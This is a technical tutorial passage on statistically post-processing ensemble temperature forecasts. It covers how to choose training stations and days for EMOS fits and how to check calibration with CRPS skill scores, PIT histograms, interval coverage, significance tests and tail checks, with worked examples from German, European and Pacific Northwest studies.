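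A weighted score is worth trying only when decisions depend on a known threshold and there are enough past cases beyond it, which usually requires pooling data from several stations. The forecaster should use it alongside the ordinary CRPS and test the result on all nights, including those when the extreme did not occur.

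## Choosing the stations and days to train on

Pooling data from several stations provides more cases of rare events, but it also makes places with different forecast errors share the same coefficients. Similarly, a longer training period provides more cases but mixes seasons and perhaps versions of the weather model. In tests on temperatures in central Europe, the choice of stations changed the mean CRPS by 10% or more, and the choice of days changed it by a few per cent. Both choices usually matter more than whether the coefficients are fitted by minimum CRPS or maximum likelihood.

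### Local, global and semi-local fits

A local fit uses only the past forecasts and observations of one station, so every station has its own a, b, c and d. A global fit, which some papers call regional, pools all the stations and applies one set of coefficients everywhere. A semi-local fit groups stations with similar climates or forecast errors and estimates one set of coefficients for each group.

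Suppose a region has two stations, one in a hollow and one on a hilltop. Forecasts are 1 °C too warm in the hollow and 1 °C too cold on the hilltop, and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 1.4 °C at both. A global fit finds an average bias of zero, so it does not correct the mean and raises σ to about 1.7 °C to cover the difference between the stations. On a night when the ensemble mean is 2 °C at both, the chances of frost are as follows.

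| Station | Local μ (°C) | Local fit | Global μ (°C) | Global fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow | 1.0 | 24% | 2.0 | 12% |
| Hilltop | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0 | 12% |

The global figure is close to the average frequency of frost at the two stations, so the forecasts look calibrated if the forecaster checks both stations together. But the global figure is half the true chance of frost in the hollow and more than seven times the true chance on the hilltop. The expected CRPS is 0.98 °C with the global fit and 0.79 °C with the local fit.

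A global fit can correct only errors that the stations share, such as a model that is too cold across the whole region or an ensemble that is too narrow everywhere. A local fit also corrects the lasting effects of a station's surroundings and adjusts σ to the usual size of the forecast errors there. However, it applies the same offset whether or not the cause of an error is present that night. If a hollow is 3 °C colder than forecast on clear nights but no colder on cloudy ones, and the two are equally common, the offset lowers every night's forecast by 1.5 °C.

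Gneiting and colleagues pooled all the stations in their region. They had 56,489 temperature observations for 102 days of forecasts, or about 550 a day, so a 40-day training window held roughly 22,000 cases. The number of independent cases was much smaller because neighbouring stations share the same weather. Fitting a separate, local model to each station became common later. According to Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, local models generally do better if the training window is long enough for a stable fit. Global models, which pool the stations, need a far shorter window but are poorly suited to large, varied areas.

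### A test at German stations

Rasp and Lerch compared local and global fits on 48-hour forecasts from the 50-member ECMWF ensemble. They used 537 German stations, trained on either 2015 alone or 2007 to 2015, and tested on 2016. The test set had 182,218 cases from 499 stations. The table gives the mean CRPS in degrees.

| Forecast | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
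| Global fit | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Local fit | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The global fit improved the raw score by 13%, and local coefficients improved it by a further 11%. If the stations had equally predictable weather, leftover station biases with a standard deviation of about 0.8 °C would explain the second gain. That corresponds to a height error of about 150 m if temperature falls by 5.5 °C per kilometre. The forecasts came from an archive with grid boxes of roughly 35 by 55 km, and Rasp and Lerch did not adjust the temperatures for station height. A simple height correction might have given the global fit part of the benefit of local coefficients, and the gap between the two fits could be smaller for a model with a finer grid.

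A single model can also adapt to each station. Rasp and Lerch trained a network without hidden layers on all the stations together, but gave each station two numbers of its own, learned along with the other coefficients. With one year of data it scored 0.91, almost the same as the separate fits. Other inputs, such as station height and cloud cover, also narrow the gap between global and local models.

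Training on nine years of data instead of one barely changed either fit, because sampling error is already small with one year. Extending the efficiency calculation for minimum CRPS to all four coefficients shows that estimating them from *n* independent days raises the expected CRPS on new days by a fraction of roughly 1.4/*n* if the model is right. For one year the increase is 0.4%, so eight more years could lower a score of 0.90 by only about 0.003.

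More years of training data helped when Rasp and Lerch used them to account for the seasons. For each forecast date, they fitted the coefficients to days around the same date in all the earlier years, and the local fit's score fell to 0.88. The same change did not improve the global fit.

### How many recent days

A sliding training window consists of the latest *n* days with both forecasts and observations. The forecaster refits the coefficients each day as the window moves. A short window gives noisy coefficients, while a long one includes forecasts from a different part of the year, when the bias may have been different.

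For a Gaussian with constant μ and σ, the relative error of a σ fitted by minimum CRPS to n independent days is about √(0.62/n), or 12% for 40 days and 4% for 365. If σ is 1.4 °C, the error of the fitted offset is 0.23 °C after 40 days and 0.07 °C after a year. Real forecast errors often persist from one day to the next, which makes the fitted values noisier. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.3 that decays geometrically with lag, 40 days contain as much information about the bias as 22 independent days.

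The effect of the seasons depends on how much the bias changes over the year. Suppose it follows a smooth yearly cycle, ranging from 1 °C below its annual average to 1 °C above it. A window of *n* days gives the average bias about n/2 days ago, so the correction lags. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the offset, assuming independent errors and σ = 1.4 °C.

| Window (days) | From noise (°C) | From the seasons (°C) | Combined (°C) |
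|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 180 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 365 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The combined error hardly changes between 20 and 40 days, so tuning the length precisely has little benefit. A half-year window is worse than a full-year window because its correction is three months late, while a full year averages over all the seasons. With a seasonal cycle half as large, the best window would be about 50 days.

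Gneiting and colleagues tested training windows of every length from 19 to 62 days, using pressure forecasts and coefficients pooled over the whole region. They compared the windows on the same 39 days between 24 April and 30 June 2000. Errors fell sharply as the window grew to 30 days, stayed about level to 45 days, and then rose slowly, presumably because of seasonal changes in bias. Windows shorter than 30 days also gave predictive distributions that were too narrow. With so few days, the coefficients fit some of the noise in the training data, so errors on the training days are smaller than errors on new days.

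They chose a 40-day training window and found that it also worked well for temperature. They reported the comparison of window lengths for pressure, though later papers sometimes cite it as a temperature test. The 40 days include only days on which the ensemble ran, which was not every day, so the window for the 30 June forecast spanned 75 calendar days. An ensemble that runs daily would provide nearly twice as many cases over the same span.

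Later studies of temperature have mostly used windows of similar length. Flos and colleagues, for example, used 30 days. *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* compared windows of 15 to 50 days at German stations and settled on 25. Longer windows improved local fits only negligibly. The comparison used 15 months of data, so it could not include windows of several years.

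Much longer windows can perform better when enough data are available. Lerch and Baran (2015), in *Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models*, cite a study of the ECMWF ensemble in which windows of 365 to 1,816 days were best for local fits. The two findings are compatible, since a short window can be the best of those under 50 days and still perform worse than one that covers whole years. Which performs better depends mainly on the size of the seasonal cycle in the bias.

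### Adding the same season from earlier years

With several years of forecasts, it is possible to avoid both the noise of a short training window and the outdated data of a long one. Gneiting and colleagues had already wanted to include data from earlier years, but their ensemble had been running for less than six months. Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, tested the idea with ECMWF temperature forecasts from March 2010 to March 2019. They chose 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, five each in the plains, the foothills and the Alps, and forecast 12 to 72 hours ahead. They fitted each station separately by maximum likelihood, with log σ as a linear function of the spread.

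They compared four ways of training:

- The ordinary sliding window used the latest 40 days.
- The regularised window used the same days but started each fit from the previous day's coefficients and stopped after one step of the BFGS search, so that the coefficients could change only gradually.
- The extended window added, from each of up to four earlier years, the 81 days centred on the same date.
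- The smooth seasonal model used four full years and allowed each coefficient to follow a smooth yearly curve.

For the last of these, the equations become

μ = a(t) + b(t) × (ensemble mean)

log σ = c(t) + d(t) × s

where t is the day of the year. Each curve joins up at the end of December, and a penalty on rapid changes keeps it smooth. The forecaster fits the model once instead of every day.

The ordinary window gave coefficients that fluctuated erratically during the year and differed greatly between years, especially those for σ. At Innsbruck, in the Alps, the slope b in forecasts for midday was close to 1 in summer and lower in the cold season. At Hamburg it stayed near 1 all year, so there was little real seasonal change to capture. Both multi-year methods produced steady coefficients at both stations.

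The multi-year methods also improved the CRPS, by a median of about 3% to 5% compared with the ordinary window. When the weather model did not change, the largest gains were at the Alpine stations. The reduction in estimation noise from having more training cases accounts for most of an improvement of this size. The extended window has 40 + 4 × 81 = 364 cases, and going from 40 independent cases to 364 should lower the expected CRPS by about 3%.

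Limiting the search to one step was much less successful. It improved the forecasts slightly in the plains and foothills but made them worse in the Alps, because some coefficients changed too slowly to follow the seasons. Lang (2019), replying to the paper's reviewers, reported that three steps a day reduced both the gains and the losses, bringing the results closer to those of the ordinary window. In results reported in the same reply, the two multi-year methods also did best for daily rainfall.

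Rasp and Lerch found little difference between training on recent days and training on a fixed set, which appears to conflict with these results. Their fixed set was a full year or more of data with constant coefficients, which gives estimates with little noise but no seasonal adjustment. A short sliding window adjusts to the season but gives noisier estimates, so the two methods can easily score about the same. In both studies, the best local fits combined several years of data with coefficients that varied by season.

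### When the weather model changes

Forecasting centres regularly upgrade their models, and the new model may not share the old one's errors. The main argument for short training windows is that they soon exclude forecasts from the old model. Lang and colleagues tested this argument on the ECMWF upgrade of 8 March 2016, which gave the ensemble a finer grid. They chose this upgrade because a finer grid changes the height of the model's terrain, which can directly change the temperature bias at a station.

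They trained and tested the models in three periods. In the first, both the training and test data came from before the upgrade. In the second, training began with old forecasts and testing covered the two years after the upgrade. This disadvantaged the smooth seasonal model most, because they fitted it once to old data and never updated it. The third period came later, when the multi-year training data contained forecasts from both versions and the 40-day windows contained only new ones.

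In the plains and foothills, the multi-year methods kept most of their advantage in all three periods. Old data did the most harm in the Alps in the two years after the upgrade, but even then the multi-year methods did about as well as the ordinary short window, and they regained their advantage in the third period. The smooth seasonal model's results varied more from station to station after the upgrade, as we would expect, because its coefficients could not adapt.

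The upgrade was a fairly mild test. Lang reported that the largest change in the model's terrain was 47.4 m, at Altdorf in the Swiss Alps. At 5.5 °C per kilometre, this would shift the bias by about 0.26 °C, close to the noise in an offset fitted to 40 days. The sliding-window coefficients at Altdorf showed no clear adjustment in the first 40 days after the upgrade. Lang and colleagues caution that another upgrade or ensemble could give a different result.

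We can estimate how large a change in bias would justify discarding the old data. An uncorrected shift of Δ in the forecast mean raises the expected CRPS by a fraction of about Δ²/(2σ²). Estimating all four coefficients from 40 days instead of a year raises it by about 3%. The two increases are equal when Δ is a quarter of σ, or about 0.35 °C if σ is 1.4 °C. Old forecasts are worth keeping if the shift is smaller than this, but a short window of new forecasts should do better if the shift is much larger.

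A centre can avoid the problem by making reforecasts, which are runs of the new model for past dates. They provide years of training data from a single model version. Gneiting and colleagues considered the approach attractive but thought that in many cases it required too much computation.

### Stations with short records

A new station has few observations, and when the ensemble is new, every station has a short record of forecasts to train on. ECMWF's AI ensemble, for example, became operational on 1 July 2025. When Kocsis and Baran studied its wind forecasts up to the end of November, they had 153 days of data for 9,246 stations.

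A global fit is the least noisy option, but a local fit can beat it even with a short record. In the German test of the Bayesian method, local fits to 25 days had a mean CRPS of 1.42, compared with 1.79 for global fits to the same days. Semi-local fits are most useful when the record is shorter than 25 days or the model has many coefficients.

Lerch and Baran developed two such methods for wind speed. Their ensemble had 52 members from several weather models, and their data covered 1,738 stations in Europe and North Africa for only 161 days. The most detailed version of their model had 15 coefficients, too many to fit separately at each station. They could fit a simpler version locally, but about 0.1% of the fits failed, and for those they used coefficients from earlier days.

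The first method adds data from the most similar stations to each station's training set. Lerch and Baran tried several measures of similarity, and the best compared the distributions of both observed winds and forecast errors. On this measure, most of the stations similar to Ouessant, an island off north-western France, were on coasts and islands in northern Europe. Those most like Vienna were inland, largely in France, Germany and Poland. Groups of about 10 to 25 stations, including the station itself, gave the best results. Choosing the geographically nearest stations worked less well, and for the simpler model, adding more of them generally made the forecasts worse.

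The second method uses *k*-means clustering, which divides the stations into *k* groups so that each station is as close as possible to the average of its group. Lerch and Baran described each station by 12 evenly spaced quantiles of the observed wind and 12 of the forecast error over the training window. They fitted one set of coefficients to each group, which requires far fewer fits than treating every station separately. They could also update the groups every day, which improved the CRPS by about 1% to 5% over fixed groups.

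The mean CRPS was 1.058 for the raw ensemble, 0.955 for the best global fit and about 0.790 for the simpler local fit, with 80-day windows for both fits. Clustered fits improved up to about 100 groups, or 17 stations per group, though most of the gain came by 40 to 70 groups. When forecast errors were used to form the clusters, these fits beat the local fit over a wide range of settings. Window length mattered much less than the choice of similarity measure.

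These scores are for wind, so they do not show how large the gain would be for temperature. The principle should still apply, because a frost hollow has more in common with another frost hollow 200 km away than with the ridge above it. Temperature also has a strong yearly cycle, so the forecaster should compare stations over the same dates. Otherwise, a station with records only from January would seem to have a very cold climate.

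### Places with no observations

A grower whose orchard has no weather station can get forecasts from the ensemble but has no past errors to correct them with. The simplest solution is to use global coefficients, which apply anywhere but omit the effects of the site. Better methods estimate local coefficients from nearby or similar stations.

*Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation* takes the first approach. It treats a and b as surfaces over the map, with values more alike at nearby places than at distant ones. The data determine how quickly the similarity fades with distance. A station with little information of its own gets coefficients close to those of its neighbours, and the surfaces also provide coefficients for places between stations. The predictive distribution allows for uncertainty in the coefficients, which ordinary EMOS ignores.

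The authors tested the method on 24-hour forecasts at 518 German stations from March 2010 to April 2011, with a 25-day window.

| Forecast | Mean CRPS | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| Global fit | 1.79 | 2.49 |
| Local fit | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| Bayesian method | 1.40 | 1.97 |

The Bayesian method had a CRPS just over 1% better than the local fit, a statistically significant difference, but it did not improve the absolute error. Its advantage was therefore in describing uncertainty rather than in the central forecast. None of the three fitted models used the ensemble spread, and the Bayesian method used a single σ for the whole country. It still beat fitting a separate σ for each station, perhaps because a σ fitted to 25 days has a relative error of about 16%. All the scores are much higher than in Rasp and Lerch's test despite the shorter lead time, so only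 comparisons within each study are meaningful.

The test covered stations that had contributed training data, so it does not show how well the surfaces work between stations, where the method would be most useful. A smooth surface could do poorly in mountains, since a valley floor and a summit may be only a few kilometres apart.

Baran and Lakatos (2024), in *Clustering-based spatial interpolation of parametric post-processing models*, matched places by similarity instead. Their data were ECMWF wind forecasts one to ten days ahead for 674 stations in Europe, Asia and Australia. They fitted the coefficients at 506 stations and tested them at the other 168, as if those had no observations. The procedure has three steps:

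1. Cluster the stations with observations and fit one set of coefficients to each cluster.
2. Describe every place, with or without a station, by its recent ensemble forecasts, and find the average description for each cluster.
3. Give each place without observations the coefficients of the cluster whose average description is closest to its own.

The match uses forecasts because they exist everywhere. At every lead time, this worked better for the clustered fits than assigning each place to the geographically closest cluster. For local fits, copying the coefficients of the nearest station was slightly better at short lead times, but still did worse than clusters based on forecasts. The clustered method also beat the global fit and the raw ensemble at the held-out stations.

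Lakatos applied the same procedure to temperature, training on 69 German stations and holding out 30. The comparison included neural networks that forecast for any place directly from the inputs for that place. One type passed information between stations within 50 km, and another learned which stations were relevant. No method was best on every measure in every group of stations, so the newer networks have not made clustering obsolete.

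Lakatos also combined EMOS with each network by taking a weighted average of their predictive distributions. Using separate weights for stations below 300 m, from 300 to 700 m and above 700 m gave a small but significant improvement at the held-out stations. This suggests that the best weights depend partly on station height, although 30 stations are too few to test this thoroughly in high mountains.

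### A guide to choosing the data

The length of the record is the best starting point for choosing stations and days. The boundaries below are approximate, and the forecaster can test neighbouring options on past days not used for training.

| Record at the place | Stations to use | Days to use |
|---|---|---|
| None | The cluster with the most similar forecasts | The same days as for that cluster |
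| Less than a month | The station and 10 to 25 similar ones | All available days |
| One month to a year | The station alone, or with similar ones if its coefficients are unstable | The latest 30 to 45 days |
| One to three years | The station alone | The latest 40 days plus the same season in earlier years |
| Four years or more | The station alone | The same, or a smooth seasonal model |

Lang and colleagues also recommend switching from a sliding window to multi-year data once the record is longer than a year. Three or four weeks of data may be enough for a global fit to a dense network, but a local fit is nearly always better if a few years are available.

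In flat country with similar stations, global and semi-local fits lose less accuracy compared with local fits, and old data remain useful through most model upgrades. Local coefficients matter more in mountains and on coasts, where neighbouring stations can have opposite biases. Mountain stations also gain the most from multi-year data while the model is stable, but they are at the greatest risk of a poor fit from old data when the model's terrain changes.

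After an upgrade, the forecaster should look up the change in terrain height at each station and convert it to a temperature. If the result is less than a quarter of σ, the forecaster can keep the existing training data. If it is larger and there are reforecasts, they should replace the old forecasts. Without reforecasts, one compromise is to keep b, c and d from the long record and re-estimate only the offset a from forecasts since the upgrade. With 40 new days, estimating that one coefficient raises the CRPS by about 1.3%, compared with more than 3% for all four.

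## Checking whether the fitted forecasts are calibrated

Every check needs days that the fit did not use, because good results on the training days do not guarantee good probabilities on new ones. A sliding window provides such days automatically, since each forecast depends only on earlier days. With a fixed training set, the forecaster should hold back at least a whole year, as Rasp and Lerch did with 2016. Holding back scattered days is a weaker test, because the training data then include neighbouring days with much the same weather. The forecaster should also choose the window length and the link before looking at the held-out days. Otherwise the scores will partly reflect choices that happened to suit those days.

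The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the mean CRPS of the fitted forecasts and of the baselines on the same cases, and convert each comparison to a skill score.
2. Plot the PIT histogram.
3. Count how many observations fell inside a central prediction interval, and calculate the interval's average width.
4. Repeat these steps for each station, each season and each class of predicted spread.

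The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the fit's mean CRPS to the baseline's. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as good as the baseline, and negative for a worse one. In the German test, the local fit had a mean CRPS of 0.90 and the raw ensemble had 1.16, so the skill score is 22%. The scores are averaged before dividing because an average of nightly ratios would depend heavily on nights when the baseline scored close to zero.

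### Three baselines

A fit can have an impressive skill score simply because the baseline is poor. Three baselines together show where the improvement comes from.

| Comparison | What a lower CRPS indicates |
|---|---|
| Bias-corrected ensemble against raw ensemble | Correcting the bias helps |
| Regression with constant σ against bias-corrected ensemble | A realistic average width helps |
| EMOS against regression with constant σ | The ensemble spread helps |

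Jewson argues that the only real test of the spread term is to make forecasts with and without it and compare them out of sample. The two versions need the same equation for μ, the same training days and the same fitting method. Beating the raw ensemble doesn't show that the spread term is worth including, since EMOS can easily do that with d equal to zero.

In *Five guidelines for the evaluation of site-specific medium range probabilistic temperature forecasts*, Jewson and Ziehmann warn against comparing an ensemble's probabilities with those from a single model run, because it mixes the value of the ensemble mean with the value of the spread. They also recommend using thermometer readings instead of a weather centre's gridded analysis, and reporting results for individual sites. They found no published study, including their own, that followed all their guidelines.

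A result from one ensemble may not hold for another. In *Comparing the ensemble mean and the ensemble standard deviation as inputs*, Jewson treats the relative value of the mean and the spread as a question about a specific forecast system.

### Reading the PIT histogram

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, in *Verification*, illustrate the common histogram shapes with 100,000 simulated observations and several faulty forecasts. For three of those faults, the table gives the expected share of PIT values in the lowest and highest tenths of the range from 0 to 1. Calibrated forecasts would have 10% in each.

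| Fault | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth | Shape | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ is 25% too small | 17% | 17% | U | c too low, often after a short training window |
| σ is twice the right size | 0.5% | 0.5% | Hump | c too high, or a global fit used at a predictable station |
| μ is too warm by half of σ | 22% | 4% | Slope down to the right | a too high, or training data from another season or model version |

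A histogram that slopes up to the right means that the forecasts are too cold. Peaks at both ends combined with a central hump suggest that the errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and changing the coefficients will not fix this.

A U shape can also come from a bias that changes sign, such as forecasts that are too warm in summer and too cold in winter. Raising c would flatten the histogram but leave the bias in place, so it is best to check the seasonal histograms for opposite slopes first.

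Errors in b and d may hardly affect the overall histogram. To check b, the forecaster can split the cases into warm and cold groups by ensemble mean and plot a histogram for each. If b is too high, the forecasts are too warm on warm days and too cold on cold days, so the two histograms slope in opposite directions. The forecaster can check d by splitting the cases by ensemble spread instead. If d is too high, the histogram is U-shaped when the spread is small and hump-shaped when it is large.

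Small samples produce uneven histograms even when the forecasts are calibrated. With 365 independent days and ten bins, each bar should contain about 36 cases, but counts from 25 to 48 are consistent with chance. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen compared five forecast distributions on 1,000 cases simulated from a Gaussian, and by eye could identify only one as clearly uncalibrated. A chi-squared test checks whether the bars differ by more than chance would explain, but its usual form assumes independent cases. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) adapts a test of this kind to allow for correlation over time.

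Interval coverage summarizes some of the same evidence numerically. The central 66.7% interval is μ ± 0.97σ, and the central 90% interval is μ ± 1.64σ. Both are worth checking because a Gaussian can have the right coverage at one level and the wrong coverage at the other. Average width is useful for comparing methods only if their coverage is about right, and narrower intervals are then better.

### How pooling hides faults

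The hollow and hilltop from the discussion of global fits show why the fourth step matters. The global fit's forecasts were 1 °C too warm in the hollow and 1 °C too cold on the hilltop, with a σ of about 1.7 °C at both sites. The expected PIT values are as follows.

| PIT value | Hollow | Hilltop | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 37% | 4% | 21% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 28% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
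| 0.6 to 0.8 | 11% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 4% | 37% | 21% |

The two stations' separate histograms slope steeply in opposite directions, but the slopes nearly cancel when the data are pooled. The pooled histogram is so close to flat that even a year of data from both stations would not be enough to detect the difference reliably. The errors of the forecaster who switched at random between three faulty forecasts cancel in the same way. Gneiting and colleagues calculate that the cumulative distribution of that forecaster's PIT values is never more than 0.32 percentage points from uniform.

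Pooling can hide errors in the spread as well. Suppose the true σ at the valley station is 1.0 + 0.5*s*, but the forecaster uses 1.6 °C every night. On nights with spreads of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 °C, the 66.7% interval would contain 73%, 67% and 61% of observations. If the three kinds of night are equally common, the overall coverage is 67%, the same as for a calibrated forecast.

The spread-error ratio, another common check, has the same weakness. It divides the typical predicted spread by the root-mean-square error of the forecast mean, and should be close to 1. In the German test, Rasp and Lerch found a ratio of 0.51 for the raw ensemble and 0.95 after correction. However, Roberts (2026) points out in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* that errors in different weather regimes can offset one another and leave the average ratio unchanged.

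Smaller groups give noisier results. With 90 independent days, about one season at one station, the coverage of a 66.7% interval has a standard error of five percentage points. A fault that recurs at many similar stations, such as all those in valleys, is therefore stronger evidence of miscalibration than a single odd result.

### The 2005 temperature test

The Pacific Northwest temperature test by Gneiting and colleagues, with five members and 39 days of 48-hour forecasts, makes a good worked example.

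| | Raw ensemble | Bias-corrected ensemble | EMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error (°C) | 3.18 | 2.95 | 2.91 |
| Mean CRPS (°C) | 2.07 | 1.89 | 1.61 |
| Coverage of 66.7% interval | 28.7% | 31.1% | 68.6% |
| Average width (°C) | 2.55 | 2.44 | 5.43 |
| Mean logarithmic score | 21.45 | 15.50 | 2.49 |

EMOS had a skill score of 22% relative to the raw ensemble and 15% relative to the bias-corrected one. Its PIT histogram was close to flat, while those of the two ensembles were strongly U-shaped. The EMOS intervals had about the right coverage and were more than twice as wide as those of the ensembles. The two ensembles had high logarithmic scores because some observations fell far out in the tails of their narrow distributions.

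Most of the gain over the bias-corrected ensemble came from correcting the spread. The root-mean-square error of the central forecast fell by only 1.4%. We estimate that a Gaussian centred on the bias-corrected mean, with a constant and realistic σ, would have scored about 1.63. Correcting the width alone would therefore account for roughly nine tenths of the improvement from 1.89 to 1.61.

This does not show that daily changes in the spread were useful, because the study did not report a regression with constant σ. Its score can be roughly estimated from the published errors. The EMOS forecasts had a mean absolute error of 2.23 °C, or 77% of their root-mean-square error. That ratio is close to the value for a logistic distribution (76%) and lower than for a Gaussian (80%). If the errors were logistic, a Gaussian forecast with the same μ and the best constant σ would have scored about 1.60,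 no worse than EMOS. The estimate could easily be wrong by a per cent or so, but it makes a large benefit from the spread term unlikely.

Error in the mean is not enough to judge a probability forecast, as the pressure forecasts from the same test show. Bias correction lowered the root-mean-square error from 2.73 to 2.69 millibars but raised the CRPS from 1.61 to 1.66. The correction pulled the members closer together, so the interval coverage fell from 53.9% to 40.7%.

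In the temperature test, EMOS coverage was 1.9 percentage points above the target. The test had about 21,600 cases, or roughly 550 a day for 39 days. If they were all independent, the gap would be six standard errors. If all the stations varied together each day, there would be only 39 independent cases, and the gap would be a quarter of a standard error. The effective number of independent cases is somewhere in between, so the gap could be real or due to chance. Gneiting and colleagues also reported results only for all the stations together, so opposite biases at different stations may have cancelled.

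### Comparing an ensemble with a continuous distribution

A five-member ensemble and a Gaussian are different kinds of forecast, and a careless comparison can favour either. Gneiting and colleagues describe two ways to compare them fairly. The forecaster can treat the Gaussian's quantiles at 1/(*m* + 1), 2/(*m* + 1) and so on up to *m*/(*m* + 1) as an *m*-member ensemble, then plot rank histograms for both forecasts. Or the forecaster can fit a Gaussian to the raw ensemble's mean and spread, then plot PIT histograms for both.

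The second method makes a small ensemble look worse calibrated than it is, because five members give a poor estimate of the distribution they come from. Even if the members and the observation all came from the same Gaussian, a 66.7% interval calculated from the members' mean and standard deviation would contain only 57% of observations. The range of the five members would contain the correct 66.7%. The raw coverage of 28.7% in the 2005 test is for the range, so it does not have this problem.

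The spread-error ratio needs a similar correction. The mean of a few members has its own sampling error, and a standard deviation that divides by *m* is slightly too small. A perfect five-member ensemble would therefore have a ratio of 0.82. Roberts multiplies the ratio by √((*m* + 1)/(*m* − 1)) to correct for both effects.

For the CRPS, the choice is between two formulas for an ensemble:

- unadjusted: average distance from a member to the observation, minus the sum of distances over all ordered pairs of members divided by 2*m*²
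- adjusted, or fair: the same, but with 2*m*(*m* − 1) as the divisor

The unadjusted formula penalises small ensembles. If the members are independent draws from a calibrated distribution, the ensemble's average score is higher than the distribution's by a fraction 1/*m*, which is 20% for five members and 2% for 50. The adjusted formula removes this penalty, so it estimates how an infinitely large ensemble would score.

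Recent AI weather studies differ on whether to use the adjusted score. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses it so that ensemble size does not affect the average. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) uses the unadjusted score, partly because its members are not independent and partly because users receive a finite ensemble. It describes the difference as small for about 50 members. A 2% difference is small compared with the 22% gain from a local fit in Germany, but it is as large as many of the differences between versions of EMOS.

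The adjusted score is unsuitable for members derived from an EMOS forecast. If a forecaster issues the true Gaussian distribution and converts it to five evenly spaced quantiles, the adjusted formula gives those quantiles an expected score 13% better than that of the true distribution, which is impossible for a proper score. The unadjusted formula gives them a score 4% worse. Scoring the Gaussian directly with the closed-form formula avoids the problem.

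Roberts shows a related fault in methods that adjust each member using the ensemble mean. According to his formulas, choosing the adjustment that minimises the adjusted score would increase the spread of a reliable ten-member ensemble by up to about 24%, making it overdispersed.

The unadjusted score of the raw members, compared with the EMOS score, shows what users gain from EMOS in practice. The adjusted score shows how much of that gain a larger ensemble could have provided without correction.

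### Testing whether a difference in score is real

Two methods almost never have exactly the same mean CRPS, so the forecaster needs to know how large a difference could arise by chance. The usual tool is the Diebold–Mariano test. It uses the difference between the two scores on each day, which removes much of the variation caused by easy and difficult days. For *n* daily forecasts at one station, the test statistic is

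t = √n × (mean difference) / v

where v² is the variance of the daily differences plus twice their autocovariances at lags of 1 to k − 1 days, for forecasts k days ahead. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose one method beats another by 0.03 °C over a year, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.25 °C. Without the autocovariances, t is 2.3, which is significant. If the forecasts are for two days ahead and differences on successive days have a correlation of 0.3, t falls to 1.8 and the result is no longer significant. The limit of k − 1 days applies to ideal forecasts, so the forecaster should also check for correlation at longer lags, which a seasonal bias could cause.

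Testing many stations creates another problem. With 499 stations and no real differences, about 25 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Rasp and Lerch dealt with this by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results. It takes three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest p-value that is no greater than 0.05 × (its rank) / (number of stations).
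3. Count that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

If only one station stood out, its p-value would have to be 0.0001 or less. If 350 did, the threshold would be about 0.035.

After this adjustment, the local EMOS fit trained on 2015 was significantly better than the global fit at 71.3% of stations and significantly worse at 0.2%, or one station. It was significantly better than the raw ensemble at 96.2% of stations. The global fit was significantly better than the raw ensemble at 83.2% and significantly worse at 0.6%. Correction therefore improved forecasts at most stations and rarely made them worse, which the mean CRPS alone does not show.

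To test the whole network, the forecaster can average the differences over all stations each day and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the daily averages. The forecaster can also use a bootstrap, which recalculates the mean difference many times from randomly resampled data. It should resample blocks of consecutive days and keep each day's stations together. Treating every observation as independent would greatly overstate the evidence, since the German test had 182,218 cases but only 366 days.

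Scores can be misleading when there are too few cases, even if the cases are independent. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen drew 1,000 observations from a skewed Gumbel distribution and compared five forecasts, including the true distribution. The CRPS ranked the true distribution third, but the ranking was correct with a million observations. They recommend reporting confidence intervals and using more than one proper score.

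### Checking the tails

The mean CRPS is a poor measure of how well a forecast predicts rare events because they contribute little to it. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, a Gaussian with constant μ and σ fitted by minimum CRPS scores only about 0.05% worse than the true distribution. But errors larger than three times their standard deviation occur six times as often as the Gaussian implies.

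The PIT histogram can also miss miscalibration in the tails. With ten bins, an event that the forecast gave a 1 in 20 chance can fall in the same bar as one it gave a 1 in 2,000 chance. Finer bins do not fully solve the problem. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proves that a forecaster can have perfectly uniform PIT values without being calibrated in the tails.

Wessel and colleagues use two checks for events beyond a threshold. They apply the checks to high wind speeds, but both also work for low temperatures.

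The first check compares the number of events with the sum of the predicted probabilities. Suppose that over 1,000 nights the probabilities of a temperature below −8 °C add up to 12, but 21 such nights occur. The ratio of observed to expected events is 1.75. If the nights are independent, the count would typically differ from 12 by three or four by chance, so the forecasts probably understate the risk.

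The second check tests whether frosts are as severe as predicted. For each night below the threshold, the forecaster divides the predicted probability of a temperature at or below the one observed by the predicted probability of a temperature below the threshold. With a threshold of 0 °C, the corrected valley forecast gives 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56, for the night when the temperature was −0.5 °C. If the forecasts are calibrated, these ratios should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 0 would mean that frosts, when they occur, are more severe than predicted. A method can pass one check and fail the other, so both are needed.

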